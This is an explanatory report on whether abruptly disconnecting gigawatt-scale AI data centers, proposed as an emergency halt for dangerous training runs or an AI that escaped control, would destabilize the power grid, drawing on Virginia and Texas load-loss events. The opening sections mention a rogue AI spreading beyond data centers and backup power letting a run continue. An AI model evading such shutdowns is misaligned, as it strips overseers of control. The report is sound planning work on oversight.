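# Grid Stability Risks of Abruptly Dropping Gigawatt-Scale Data-Center Load

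## How a power grid reacts when a large load disappears

The data centers that train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems each draw hundreds of megawatts (MW) of electricity. The largest now draw about one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some AI governance researchers therefore list cutting the power among the ways a government could stop a dangerous training run or a system that had escaped its operator's control. Such an order would also remove a very large *load*, or source of demand, from the electricity grid within seconds. The question is whether a deliberate cut of that size could cause outages for other customers and, if so, how large a cut would have to be before an authority needed to make it in stages.

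*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists unplugging a data center from both its primary and backup power as one form of emergency chip shutdown. It notes that this would also switch off any important non-AI computing in the same building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that authorities may need to be able to shut down data centers rapidly, and considers this fairly simple technically as long as the AI system remains inside data centers. For a system that has spread to personal computers, it suggests shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a possible research topic.

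*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) puts disconnection from the grid last on a six-step ladder of responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The paper does not recommend such a cut and concludes that US authorities could not lawfully make one fast enough. Legislators have so far targeted operators rather than their power supply. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposes letting a British minister direct the shutdown of data centers in an AI emergency, but does not mention their electricity supply. The US AI Kill Switch Act would have developers disable their own models on government order, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. If an operator obeys such an order and thousands of servers stop computing at once, the grid still loses most of their demand, even though no one has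 disconnected them.

### Frequency, which everyone shares

A power grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generators have to produce what customers and line losses consume at every instant. Most large power plants use steam, gas or water to turn a heavy rotor. In North America, these rotors turn at speeds that make the current alternate 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). When a large load disappears, the turbines keep pushing as hard as before, but there is less electrical load opposing them. The surplus energy speeds up the rotors, which raises the frequency. Losing a generator slows the rotors and lowers the frequency.

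Alternating-current lines also hold the rotors in step with one another. A rotor that runs slightly ahead delivers more power, which slows it down, and one that lags delivers less power and catches up. All the generators in a connected region therefore run at the same frequency, apart from brief swings in the first seconds after a disturbance. The United States has three such regions, called *interconnections*: the Eastern, the Western and the Texas. A sudden loss of load in Virginia also raises the frequency in Florida and Minnesota, which are in the same interconnection.

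The same loss moves a small interconnection further than a large one. Gravois, in *Engaging with Large Loads*, an undated article by an engineer at the Texas grid operator, counted 24 events from November 2023 onward in which large electronic loads dropped by between 102 and 432 MW during a fault. The Texas frequency typically rose to between 60.02 and 60.04 Hz. In the much larger Eastern Interconnection it took a loss of about 1,500 MW of data-center load, in July 2024, to reach 60.047 Hz, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.)

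At first, *inertia*, the energy stored in the spinning machines, limits how fast the frequency rises. The more inertia a grid has, the longer a given surplus of power takes to speed the machines up. Solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and have no rotor turning in step with the grid, so inertia is lower in hours when they displace conventional plants. Over the next several seconds, *governors*, the controllers on the turbines, detect the higher speed and close the valves that admit steam, gas or water. This stops the rise but leaves the frequency somewhat above 60 Hz. Control rooms then lower the output of selected plants over the following minutes to bring it back.

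This response works only if the grid has enough *footroom*, the amount by which running generators and batteries can reduce their output, or absorb power, at short notice. A coal or gas plant cannot run stably below a certain minimum output, and US nuclear plants normally run near full power around the clock. Footroom is plentiful on a hot afternoon, when many plants are running well above their minimum, but operators may have much less on a mild spring night, when demand is low and much of the fleet is already near its minimum. An emergency order to stop a training run could come at either time.

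A frequency rise of a few hundredths of a hertz does no harm. A much larger rise can make turbine blades vibrate destructively, so protective relays disconnect generators that run too fast. If several generators trip together, the surplus of power can turn into a shortage, and frequency then falls. If it falls far enough, automatic relays begin to disconnect ordinary customers, so cutting more load than the grid can handle could cause blackouts.

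### Voltage, which is local

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through lines and equipment. It varies by location, and engineers usually state it in *per unit* (pu), a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.07 pu is 7% too high. Sustaining voltage takes *reactive power*, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields without doing net work. Reactive power (measured in MVAR) is hard to send over long distances because the lines absorb much of it. Each area therefore has to balance its own supply, and a surplus in Ohio does little for a substation in Virginia.

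Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage at their far end. Utilities compensate by connecting *capacitor banks*, which supply reactive power, near large loads. When the load disappears, the current in the lines drops and they absorb far less reactive power; very lightly loaded lines even supply it. The capacitor banks keep supplying as much as before, so voltage around the site jumps almost immediately. Operators can lower it by switching off capacitor banks, as they did in July 2024, or by switching on *reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power. Nearby generators also adjust automatically, within limits.

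High voltage stresses insulation and can cause protective equipment to disconnect lines, generators and other customers. Data centers are particularly exposed because their own protection disconnects them when voltage leaves the range their equipment accepts. An overvoltage after a cut at one site could therefore cause neighboring sites to disconnect, and that further loss of load would raise the voltage more. This is one reason a cut that an entire interconnection could absorb might be too large for the grid in the county where it happens.

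When a data center disconnects, the nearby generators that had been feeding it send that power over the remaining lines to more distant customers until they reduce output. Gravois describes this problem for an interface, a group of lines that together carry power into or out of an area. Operators cap the flow on an interface to prevent instability and cascading outages, and a sudden loss of load behind it can immediately push the flow above the cap. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the Texas grid operator, has lowered the caps on some interfaces as a precaution. The lower caps force generators behind those interfaces to produce less even when nothing goes wrong.

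### A grid planned around losing generators

For most of the history of electric power, the largest thing a grid could lose in an instant was a power plant or a line importing power. A large generating unit produces 1,000 MW or more, and one fault can take all of it offline. Load was spread across millions of homes, shops and factories, which had no reason to switch off in the same second unless the grid had already failed.

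Grid planners have prepared more for a sudden shortage of power than for a sudden surplus. Operators hold reserves mainly in plants that can quickly raise their output, and utilities install relays that disconnect blocks of customers if frequency falls too low. After the July 2024 event, NERC noted that planners had historically accounted for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous load losses of that size.

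Data centers differ from traditional loads because they concentrate so much demand behind so few connections, and because that demand responds differently to disturbances. A factory full of electric motors responds largely according to the physics of the motors. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) explains that a data center's response depends on power electronics and their control settings. Demand can stay almost constant as voltage varies, then change sharply once the voltage crosses a protection threshold.

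With a deliberate cut, unlike these accidents, somebody would know beforehand, if only by minutes, and could warn the grid operators.

### Who runs what

NERC writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, and reviews disturbances. Its standards apply only to organizations on its register, and in January 2025 NERC still listed whether to register large loads as an open question. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves those standards and regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets but, like NERC, does not operate the grid. Dhakal and colleagues note that FERC's proceedings on data centers cover matters such as transmission connections, forecasting and placing data centers alongside power plants.

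*Balancing authorities* do that work, each keeping supply and demand matched within its area. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, does so for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and for Washington, D.C. It continuously calculates its *area control error* (ACE), a measure of the imbalance between supply and demand in its area, adjusted for scheduled exchanges with its neighbors and for frequency. If a data center in its area suddenly stopped drawing power, the ACE would show a surplus and PJM would instruct generators to reduce output. Utilities own the wires. The main utility in Northern Virginia is Dominion Energy, whose staff operate the local breakers and capacitor banks and would see the voltage problem first. ERCOT balances the whole Texas interconnection by itself and can exchange only modest amounts of power with the rest of the country.

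Several of these bodies can already have data centers taken off the grid, or are seeking that ability, but only to deal with shortages. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department had issued six emergency authorizations for PJM since May, which allow grid operators to make data centers switch to their own backup generators. PJM proposed a similar standing procedure in August but said it currently lacks the authority to curtail data centers itself, according to a Reuters report reposted on Slashdot. *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* (O'Donovan, 2025) reports that Texas lawmakers have given the grid operator the option of cutting power to data centers in an emergency.

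These powers are an imperfect guide to what would happen in an AI emergency. During a shortage, generators are running hard and every megawatt of load removed helps the grid. An order to stop a training run would be timed for other reasons, and might remove the same load when the grid already had power to spare.

### From the substation to the server

The largest data-center campuses usually take power from the high-voltage transmission grid through a dedicated substation. Transformers reduce the voltage in stages, and switchgear (breakers and switches) routes the power to the buildings and can isolate a faulty section. Power for the computers then passes through an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS) and distribution units to the power supplies inside the servers. Cooling equipment draws on the same site supply and also needs backup, since the servers cannot run for long without cooling.

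The UPS takes over the load when grid voltage leaves its accepted range. NERC describes three common designs. Some sites use central units of roughly 2 to 5 MW with banks of batteries, while others place many small battery units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks. The third design, a rotary UPS, stores energy in a flywheel, which carries the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine. The batteries bridge a short disturbance or, in a longer outage, last until backup generators have started.

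A data center's batteries and generators are there to keep the computers running when the grid fails, and they would do the same if a government opened the breaker at the substation. This switch from the grid to on-site power is called a *load transfer*. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they had lost their grid connection. Cutting the grid supply is therefore different from a *halt*, which stops the computation itself. The grid would lose the full load in either case, but after a load transfer the training run might continue for as long as the generators had fuel. Scher and Thiergart's version of the measure avoids this problem because it includes the backup supply.

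### How much load one site represents

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first among operating sites, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 follows at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

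These figures cover computing hardware only. To account for cooling and other overhead at peak, Epoch AI by default multiplies them by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. With those multipliers, New Carlisle would need around 1,240 MW in total and Colossus 2 around 1,320 MW. These estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The grid could also lose less load than these totals, because sites do not always run at full capacity and may generate some of their own power. A site can run many jobs for different users rather than a single training run, and all of them would lose grid power together.

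Even with these reservations, a single campus is now comparable in size to the largest load losses that grid operators treated as warnings two years ago. Abilene's computing capacity alone is nearly twice the biggest drop on Gravois's list, and the campus is in the same small interconnection. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If it drew that much from the grid, disconnecting it would remove about 1.5 times the load that Northern Virginia lost in July 2024.

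## The Virginia load losses of July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026

Northern Virginia has accidentally lost data-center load on this scale three times in just over two years. The region has the world's largest cluster of data centers. More than 200 of them are in a 30-square-mile area outside Washington, D.C., and in early 2025 they used about as much electricity as Boston, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report.

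Each loss began with a short circuit, or *fault*, on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line. The data centers' own equipment then switched them to backup power, although no utility or grid operator had asked for it.

### July 10, 2024: six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7:00 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a surge arrester, a device that diverts the energy of lightning strikes into the ground, failed on a 230 kV line and left a permanent short circuit. A short circuit draws so much current that voltage collapses for some distance around it until breakers at both ends of the line open. In its review, NERC found that voltage in the area that lost load fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu. The first dip lasted 42 milliseconds (ms).

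Most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning or a falling branch causes an arc, which dies out once the line has no power. Utilities therefore program breakers to close again automatically, a practice called *reclosing*, which restores power within seconds if the fault has cleared. On this line, the breakers at each end reclosed three times, first together, half a second after the fault, and then alternately. Because the short circuit was still there, each reclosing caused another fault and voltage dip. The area had six dips in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 ms, before the breakers stayed open.

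The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load during this sequence, all of it at data centers. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of it, and NERC found that the protection system had cleared every fault properly. About 1,260 MW of the loss came in a single step at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and that load stayed off the grid for hours.

The load dropped at about 60 separate points at once, on 25 to 30 substations, with losses of between 2 and 85 MW each (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation). The average loss was therefore about 25 MW, and the largest was less than a tenth of what the biggest AI campus now draws.

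Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle back to 60 Hz. Voltage rose to 1.07 pu, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither rise had put the grid at risk. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* called the event a near miss and said operators took drastic action to avoid widespread blackouts. NERC's measurements do not support that description, although NERC warned that a larger loss of the same kind could cause serious problems.

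### Why dips of a few hundredths of a second removed load for hours

At first, NERC's investigators could not explain why the load had not returned immediately. The dips had been extremely short, and battery systems normally return a data center to the grid once a disturbance is over. According to Bauer, the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, explained in a call with NERC that sites "lock out" after a certain number of disturbances within a set time.

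Three kinds of behavior dominated the event. The simplest is that of a *static* (battery-based) *UPS*. When the voltage dips, the battery takes over the load. Once the voltage returns to normal, usually within milliseconds, the UPS transfers the load back to the grid. A grid operator would see demand drop and quickly recover.

With a *rotary UPS*, by contrast, the load stays on the flywheel and diesel engine once they have taken over, even when grid voltage recovers. Staff usually have to transfer it back by hand, so a 42 ms dip can take a site with this equipment off the grid for much longer.

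Some data centers with static UPS systems also have a control scheme that counts voltage dips. When it counts a set number, typically three within one minute, it moves the whole site to backup power and keeps it there until staff reconnect it. This makes sense for the operator because repeated dips suggest a problem with the grid supply that may get worse.

On July 10, the surge arrester failed and voltage dipped, and the batteries at such a site would have taken over. The breakers cleared the fault, but half a second later they reclosed and caused a second dip. About 15 seconds after that, one end of the line reclosed again and caused a third dip within a minute, at which point the site would have transferred to its backup supply. The remaining three dips would not have affected it because it would already be off the grid. Lauby (2025), in *NERC Activities and Plans to Address Reliability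 Impacts from Large Load Integration*, described the scheme to federal regulators as "3 strikes you're out" and pointed out that automatic reclosing will typically produce three faults within a minute.

NERC attributes most of the loss to this interaction between the utility's reclosing and the data centers' counting of dips. If the breakers had stopped after their first attempt to reclose, there would have been only two dips, and most of the 1,260 MW would probably have returned to the grid almost at once.

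The Coalition also told NERC that data centers react to such short disturbances because cooling equipment is critical after a voltage dip and because operators design their sites around the ITIC curve. This industry guideline describes how far and for how long voltage can deviate before computing equipment may stop working. Under the guideline, equipment should tolerate a complete loss of voltage for about 20 ms, or a fall to 0.70 pu for half a second. The dips of July 10 were too deep and too long to meet either condition. By that guideline, the UPS systems were right to take over, but it did not require the sites to stay off grid power for hours afterward.

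### February 17, 2025

A similar loss occurred in February 2025, 40 days after NERC published its review. Much less is public about this event. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while Lauby gave 1,800 MW and located it in Loudoun and Fairfax counties. In an abstract, *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads*, Dominion engineer Rice attributes the company's recent load transfers to faults on 230 kV lines and notes that the resulting voltage spikes needed manual correction.

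Without a published sequence of faults, it is impossible to tell whether the counting scheme was again responsible. The event does show that the first loss, set off by one failed surge arrester, was not a fluke.

### July 22, 2026: about 3,800 MW in two waves

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it. Two of the line's three phases short-circuited just outside a substation. The load transfer that followed was the largest PJM had ever experienced, Wharton (2026) told PJM's Operating Committee two weeks later in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Dominion presented its own preliminary findings at the same meeting. Its engineers thought improperly tightened bolts had caused the sleeve to overheat.

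The protection system again worked as designed. Breakers cleared the original fault and every reclosing attempt within two to three AC cycles, or roughly 33 to 50 ms. But Dominion found that a data center had fed current back into the fault, which loads don't normally do.

The reclosing times were almost identical to those of July 2024. The table compares NERC's record of the earlier event with Dominion's log of the later one, in seconds after the first fault.

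| Event | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | 0 | 0 |
| Both ends reclose at once | 0.5 | within about 1 |
| One end recloses again | 15.9 | 16 |
| Other end recloses again | 21.3 | 21 |
| Main load loss | 15.9 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
| One end makes its last attempt | 76.2 | 76 |
| Other end makes its last attempt | 81.7 | 81 |
| Further load loss | none of comparable size | 91 (1,099 MW) |

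In January 2025, NERC had advised utilities to consider sensitive loads when setting up reclosing. Eighteen months later, this line still went through the same reclosing sequence. The main load loss came just after the third and fourth dips, as would be expected if many sites still switched to backup power after three dips, but neither PJM nor Dominion has confirmed this explanation. Wharton said only that the transfer was likely due to the data centers' *voltage ride-through*, their ability to stay connected during a disturbance.

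The 2026 event was the first of the three to include a second wave of load loss, which was more than a third the size of the first and occurred without any new equipment failure. Losing 2,970 MW pushed up the voltage across the area and, according to PJM's written account, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to transfer to backup power.

In the second loss, some sites may have responded to voltage dips rather than to the high voltage that PJM and Dominion blame. In Dominion's log, the last two reclosing attempts, each with a voltage dip, came only 15 and 10 seconds before that loss.

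#### What happened to the wider grid

PJM's total load fell 3.8%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, as Utility Dive also reported. Demand in Dominion's zone fell 22% between one minute and the next, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW.

Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, an increase about twice that of July 2024. PJM's area control error (ACE) went from −246 MW, a slight shortage, to a surplus of 3,928 MW within a minute. PJM's control room ordered generators to reduce output, and the ACE was back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, while the NERC standard allows 30. Henry (2026), chief engineer of the Texas regional reliability body, noted in *Large Load Risk* that the return to normal took longer than usual because the change in power flow was so large.

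Much of the surplus initially flowed out of PJM. PJM's flow to neighboring grid areas rose from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds, an increase of 3,185 MW. Governors at power plants far outside PJM had reduced output in response to the shared rise in frequency, and power from PJM replaced it. The lines between PJM and its neighbors carried over 3,000 MW of unscheduled power for those first minutes, and PJM had to lower its own generation to bring the flows back to schedule.

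#### Bringing the voltage down

The high voltage mainly affected Virginia and Maryland. Ting, which sells electrical sensors, measured frequency and voltage disturbances across the Eastern Interconnection, but found that the largest voltage swings were in those two states.

Dominion's log lists six capacitor banks that disconnected in the first two minutes or so. Overvoltage protection tripped some of them, and operators switched off others. Three banks opened a second after the first fault, well before Dominion logged any loss of load. One possible explanation is that static UPS systems had already briefly taken load off the grid, but Dominion has not said so. About three minutes after the fault, the company connected a reactor to absorb reactive power, and it connected another less than a minute later.

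Nearby power plants also helped. Large generators have an automatic voltage regulator, which makes them supply reactive power when voltage is low and absorb it when voltage is high. In two examples from Dominion, generation close to the data centers absorbed up to 266 MVAR, and generation farther away absorbed up to 150 MVAR.

The data centers transferred their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, whereas in 2024 most of it had stayed away for hours.

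### Figures that do not agree

PJM and Dominion have given totals for the July 2026 loss that range from 3,779 to 4,069 MW. PJM usually gives about 3,800 MW, and the two load readings from its control room differ by 3,779 MW. Dominion calculated 3,869 MW from the load in its own zone, while the two waves in its log add up to 4,069 MW. By November, PJM (2026) was describing the loss as nearly 3.9 GW, which is closest to Dominion's zone figure. Henry and Ting each put the loss at only about 3,000 MW, close to the size of the first wave alone.

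PJM's and Dominion's totals may differ because PJM's includes tens of millions of other customers, whose demand was changing at the same time. Some data centers may also have left the grid in the first wave, returned, and left again in the second, so adding the waves together would count them twice. A range of 3,800 to 4,100 MW is good enough for judging what the grid absorbed.

The timings are harder to reconcile. PJM's load had already fallen to 96,205 MW by 7:56:45, when its ACE peaked. Dominion's log lists the second wave at 7:57:40, almost a minute later. If both times are correct, nearly the whole loss happened before the second wave began. The two organizations may have used differently timed measurements, or Dominion may have logged the losses after they occurred.

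If Dominion's times are right, the waves were 67 seconds apart, long enough for automatic equipment, and perhaps a prepared operator, to start lowering the voltage. If PJM's times are right, both waves came within about 36 seconds of the first fault, and hardly anyone could have intervened.

Dominion said all of its findings were preliminary and could change with further data. It planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December. Dominion announced the analysis in connection with the broken conductor, so it may explain the hardware failure better than the data centers' behavior.

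NERC does not appear to have a review of the July 2026 event comparable to the one for 2024 either. Henry describes a draft NERC white paper on such load losses, which the draft calls *customer-initiated load reductions*. But NERC released that draft for comment on July 30, only eight days after the event.

### Sensitive equipment or uncoordinated settings

PJM holds the data centers responsible. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said at the August meeting that the fault had cleared normally and the sites should have stayed connected. He said they are too sensitive to voltage changes and "are disconnecting too early." He compared them to wind and solar farms, whose electronics were once set to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for those generators in 2019.

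Data-center engineers see the same transfers as a success. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, explains that a facility can switch to batteries and start its generators without interrupting any computing. Switching costs the operator almost nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers can be very expensive. Operators therefore chose cautious settings when data centers were still too small to affect the grid noticeably.

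Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that nobody had coordinated the data centers' protection with the utilities' reclosing. Companies then copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices now respond to a disturbance in the same way at the same moment. He wants data centers to stop using the counting schemes, and utilities to publish the reclosing sequences on the lines that supply the data centers.

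The evidence from 2024 favors Savalia's explanation. The 1,260 MW that stayed off the grid for hours disconnected at the third dip, and static UPS systems had proved able to handle each dip separately and return to grid power. Less sensitive equipment would still have helped, but a different reclosing sequence or a higher dip-count limit might have prevented most of the sustained loss. The second wave of disconnections in 2026 fits Bernabeu's complaint better. If high voltage caused those sites to disconnect, their upper voltage limits or time delays were too tight for conditions that the rest of the grid survived.

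Changing this will take time even where both sides agree. Savalia writes that some sites only need different settings, while others would need new firmware from the manufacturer or design changes that take years. Some existing equipment cannot ride through such disturbances. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposed requirements to federal regulators in November. Until such requirements take effect at existing sites, anyone planning a deliberate load cut in Virginia would have to expect neighboring data centers to behave much as they did in July 2026.

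### What carries over to a deliberate cut

In a planned cut, operators would open breakers, or sites would transfer on request, with no fault on the surrounding lines. There would be no series of voltage dips to set off the counting schemes at neighboring sites. Operators with advance notice could also switch off capacitor banks and lower generation before the cut, which nobody could do in the three Virginia events.

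Generators respond to a loss of load in the same way whatever its cause, so the July 2026 event is good evidence that the Eastern Interconnection can absorb a sudden loss of 3,800 to 4,100 MW under similar conditions. PJM reported no significant reliability impacts, and Ting found no cascading blackout.

Conditions were fairly favorable during the July 2026 loss. PJM was serving almost 100,000 MW that morning, so its generators probably had plenty of footroom, or room to reduce output. The July 2024 loss came on a summer evening, so neither loss happened at an hour when footroom was scarce.

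The second wave means that an authority could lose more load than it ordered off. In July 2026 the additional loss was 37% of the original one. At that ratio, a planned cut of 3,000 MW in Northern Virginia would remove about 4,100 MW from the grid. One event is not enough to establish the ratio as a rule, and switching off capacitor banks in advance might reduce it considerably. A planner who counted only the sites named in the order would still underestimate the risk.

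The events are less informative about a cut that lasts for days. In July 2024 frequency returned to 60 Hz within about four minutes while most of the lost load was still on backup power, so the grid could rebalance without that load. In July 2026 the load returned within half an hour, and some of it may have come back while PJM was still correcting its surplus. After a long halt, operators would need to keep generation on a lower schedule for as long as the sites stayed off. They would then have to manage the load's return, which NERC regards as a hazard in itself if sites reconnect too quickly.

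All of these losses were also spread over many sites. In 2024 no single load point lost more than 85 MW, and in 2026 the transfers occurred across two large clusters in Loudoun and Prince William counties. A cut at one AI campus could remove 1,000 MW or more from a single connection. The effect on frequency might be smaller than in July 2026, but the load on the substation and lines serving that campus would change much more than it did at any single load point in the Virginia events.

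## Estimating how far frequency would rise

Two short calculations give rough estimates of how fast frequency would start to rise after a cut in load and how high it would get. They need only a few published numbers, but they don't replace the simulations that grid operators run.

### How fast the rise begins

Until the governors begin to respond, frequency rises at this rate:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E)

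Here df/dt is the rate of rise in hertz per second, and f₀ is the frequency before the cut, normally 60 Hz. ΔP is the power surplus in megawatts, equal to the lost load. E is the kinetic energy of all machines turning in step with the grid, in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). As ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains, these machines include some customers' motors as well as generators.

For Texas, ERCOT's *Status Update Evaluation of Voltage Ride Through Requirement* (2026) gives about 201,000 MW·s of stored kinetic energy in its study base case. If 1,000 MW of load dropped under those conditions, the surplus would add 1,000 MW·s to the machines each second, about 0.5% of what they already hold. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so speed would rise by only about half that percentage, which is why the formula contains a 2. Since 0.25% of 60 Hz is 0.15 Hz, frequency would start to rise at about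 0.15 Hz per second.

ERCOT also modeled a condition with lower inertia, about 174,000 MW·s, with about 22 fewer conventional generators contributing. The same cut would then raise frequency by 0.17 Hz per second. Losing 3,200 MW of load, which ERCOT now treats as the most Texas can tolerate, would initially raise it by 0.48 to 0.55 Hz per second. If nothing responded, frequency would pass 60.4 Hz in less than a second.

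The rise in frequency soon slows because generators respond. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, attributes the rate of change to inertia only for the first half second. Control-room operators cannot act that quickly, so only automatic responses or measures arranged before the load is cut can limit the peak.

### How high it gets

Frequency stops rising mainly because governors reduce generators' output. A common governor setting, 5% *droop*, would take a generator from full output to zero if frequency rose by 5%, or 3 Hz. A 1,000 MW plant with that setting cuts its output by about 33 MW for each 0.1 Hz rise, provided it is running at least that far above its minimum. Many motors also draw slightly more power as they speed up, which helps limit the rise.

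The sum of these effects across an interconnection is its *frequency response*, in MW per 0.1 Hz. Dividing the lost load by the frequency response gives the approximate peak:

rise in Hz ≈ 0.1 × ΔP / frequency response

In July 2024, the loss of about 1,500 MW of load in Northern Virginia raised frequency by 0.047 Hz, which implies that frequency in the Eastern Interconnection rises by 0.1 Hz for about every 3,200 MW of load lost. At that ratio, disconnecting the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which has an estimated total demand of 1,240 MW, would raise frequency by about 0.04 Hz.

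The best evidence for Texas is an event near Odessa at 3:50 a.m. on December 7, 2022. Several faults hit the 138 kV network, and because a breaker failed to open, one three-phase fault lasted 19 cycles (about a third of a second), several times longer than usual. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that hundreds of loads in far West Texas dropped a total of about 1,560 MW. Only about 162 MW of that came from large electronic loads such as cryptocurrency mines, while 24 oil and gas loads accounted for about 420 MW. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took 12 minutes and 27 seconds to recover.

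*ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) puts the Odessa loss at about 1,600 MW. The Texas response was 660 to 680 MW per 0.1 Hz, depending on which total is used, or about a fifth of the Eastern figure. This estimate may be slightly too high because two generators producing 112 MW also tripped, which reduced the surplus. Subtracting their output from the loss gives about 620 MW per 0.1 Hz.

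Gravois lists eight events between 2020 and 2023 in which a single, very large industrial load on the Texas coast tripped or cut its consumption after a nearby fault. According to ERCOT (2024), the frequency rose as high as about 60.11 Hz and took seven minutes to recover. At the Odessa ratio, that rise corresponds to a loss of roughly 700 MW, somewhat less than the computing capacity of the Abilene campus.

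### Why the ratios are rough

More recent Texas events give very different numbers. ERCOT (2026) reported in its public notices that a sudden loss of 878 MW of generation on November 16, 2026, lowered the frequency to 59.949 Hz. Ten days later, ERCOT reported a loss of 648 MW and a low of 59.969 Hz. The table shows the response calculated for each event, assuming frequency started at exactly 60 Hz.

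| Event | Power lost | Peak or low | MW per 0.1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW of load | 60.047 Hz | 3,200 |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800–4,100 MW of load | 60.092 Hz | 4,100–4,400 |
| Texas, December 2022 | 1,560–1,600 MW of load | 60.235 Hz | 660–680 |
| Texas, November 16, 2026 | 878 MW of generation | 59.949 Hz | 1,700 |
| Texas, November 26, 2026 | 648 MW of generation | 59.969 Hz | 2,100 |

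For small events, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed starting frequency, because frequency constantly varies by a few hundredths of a hertz. If it had been 59.98 Hz just before the July 2024 loss, the true response would have been about 2,200 MW per 0.1 Hz, and if it had been 60.02 Hz, about 5,600 MW per 0.1 Hz. The Odessa estimate is less sensitive to this error because the rise was much larger.

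Governors also don't respond to small deviations, so that they don't adjust the turbines constantly. NERC guidance allows this *deadband* to be up to 0.036 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, while Texas requires 0.017 Hz or less from most generators. In July 2024, a governor with a 0.036 Hz deadband would have responded only to the last 0.011 Hz of the rise. A larger loss of load pushes frequency well past the deadband, so more generators respond, which may be one reason the 2026 ratio is higher.

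The timing of the losses could also explain the difference. When load is lost in several steps, governors have time to act between them, so frequency peaks lower than it would after a single loss of the same total size. Only 1,260 MW of the 2024 loss came at once, which would imply 2,700 MW per 0.1 Hz. The first wave in 2026, at 2,970 MW, would by itself imply about 3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz, the same as the usual figure for 2024. This is probably the better estimate for 2026 if Dominion's timings are correct and the two waves were more than a minute apart.

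The most important differences between the Texas events are footroom (how far generators can reduce output) and batteries. At 3:50 a.m. in December 2022, many generators may have had little footroom. In the November 2026 events, generators and batteries had to supply more power instead, and Texas had added many batteries since 2022. Neither difference means that Texas could now absorb a loss of load three times as easily. Odessa is the safer guide to a deliberate cut because it involved a surplus in the middle of the night.

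### How much Texas can lose at once

ERCOT has simulated how far frequency would rise. Its *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025) assumes a threshold of 2,600 MW of lost load, based on an assessment by ERCOT's operations staff. ERCOT's *FAQ* for large-load customers gives the assumptions of the original threshold study.

The engineers started from a snapshot of the real grid at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, the most limiting case they had found in their historical data. They had looked at inertia and at how much the running plants and batteries could reduce output in response to high frequency. They chose the case with the least room to reduce output, at a moderate level of inertia. Batteries provided 582 MW of that room. The engineers did not add any generators, loads or lines that had connected since.

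The study also assumed that the lost load would stay off. This is somewhat pessimistic for accidental losses, since many data centers return to grid power within seconds, but it is right for a deliberate cut.

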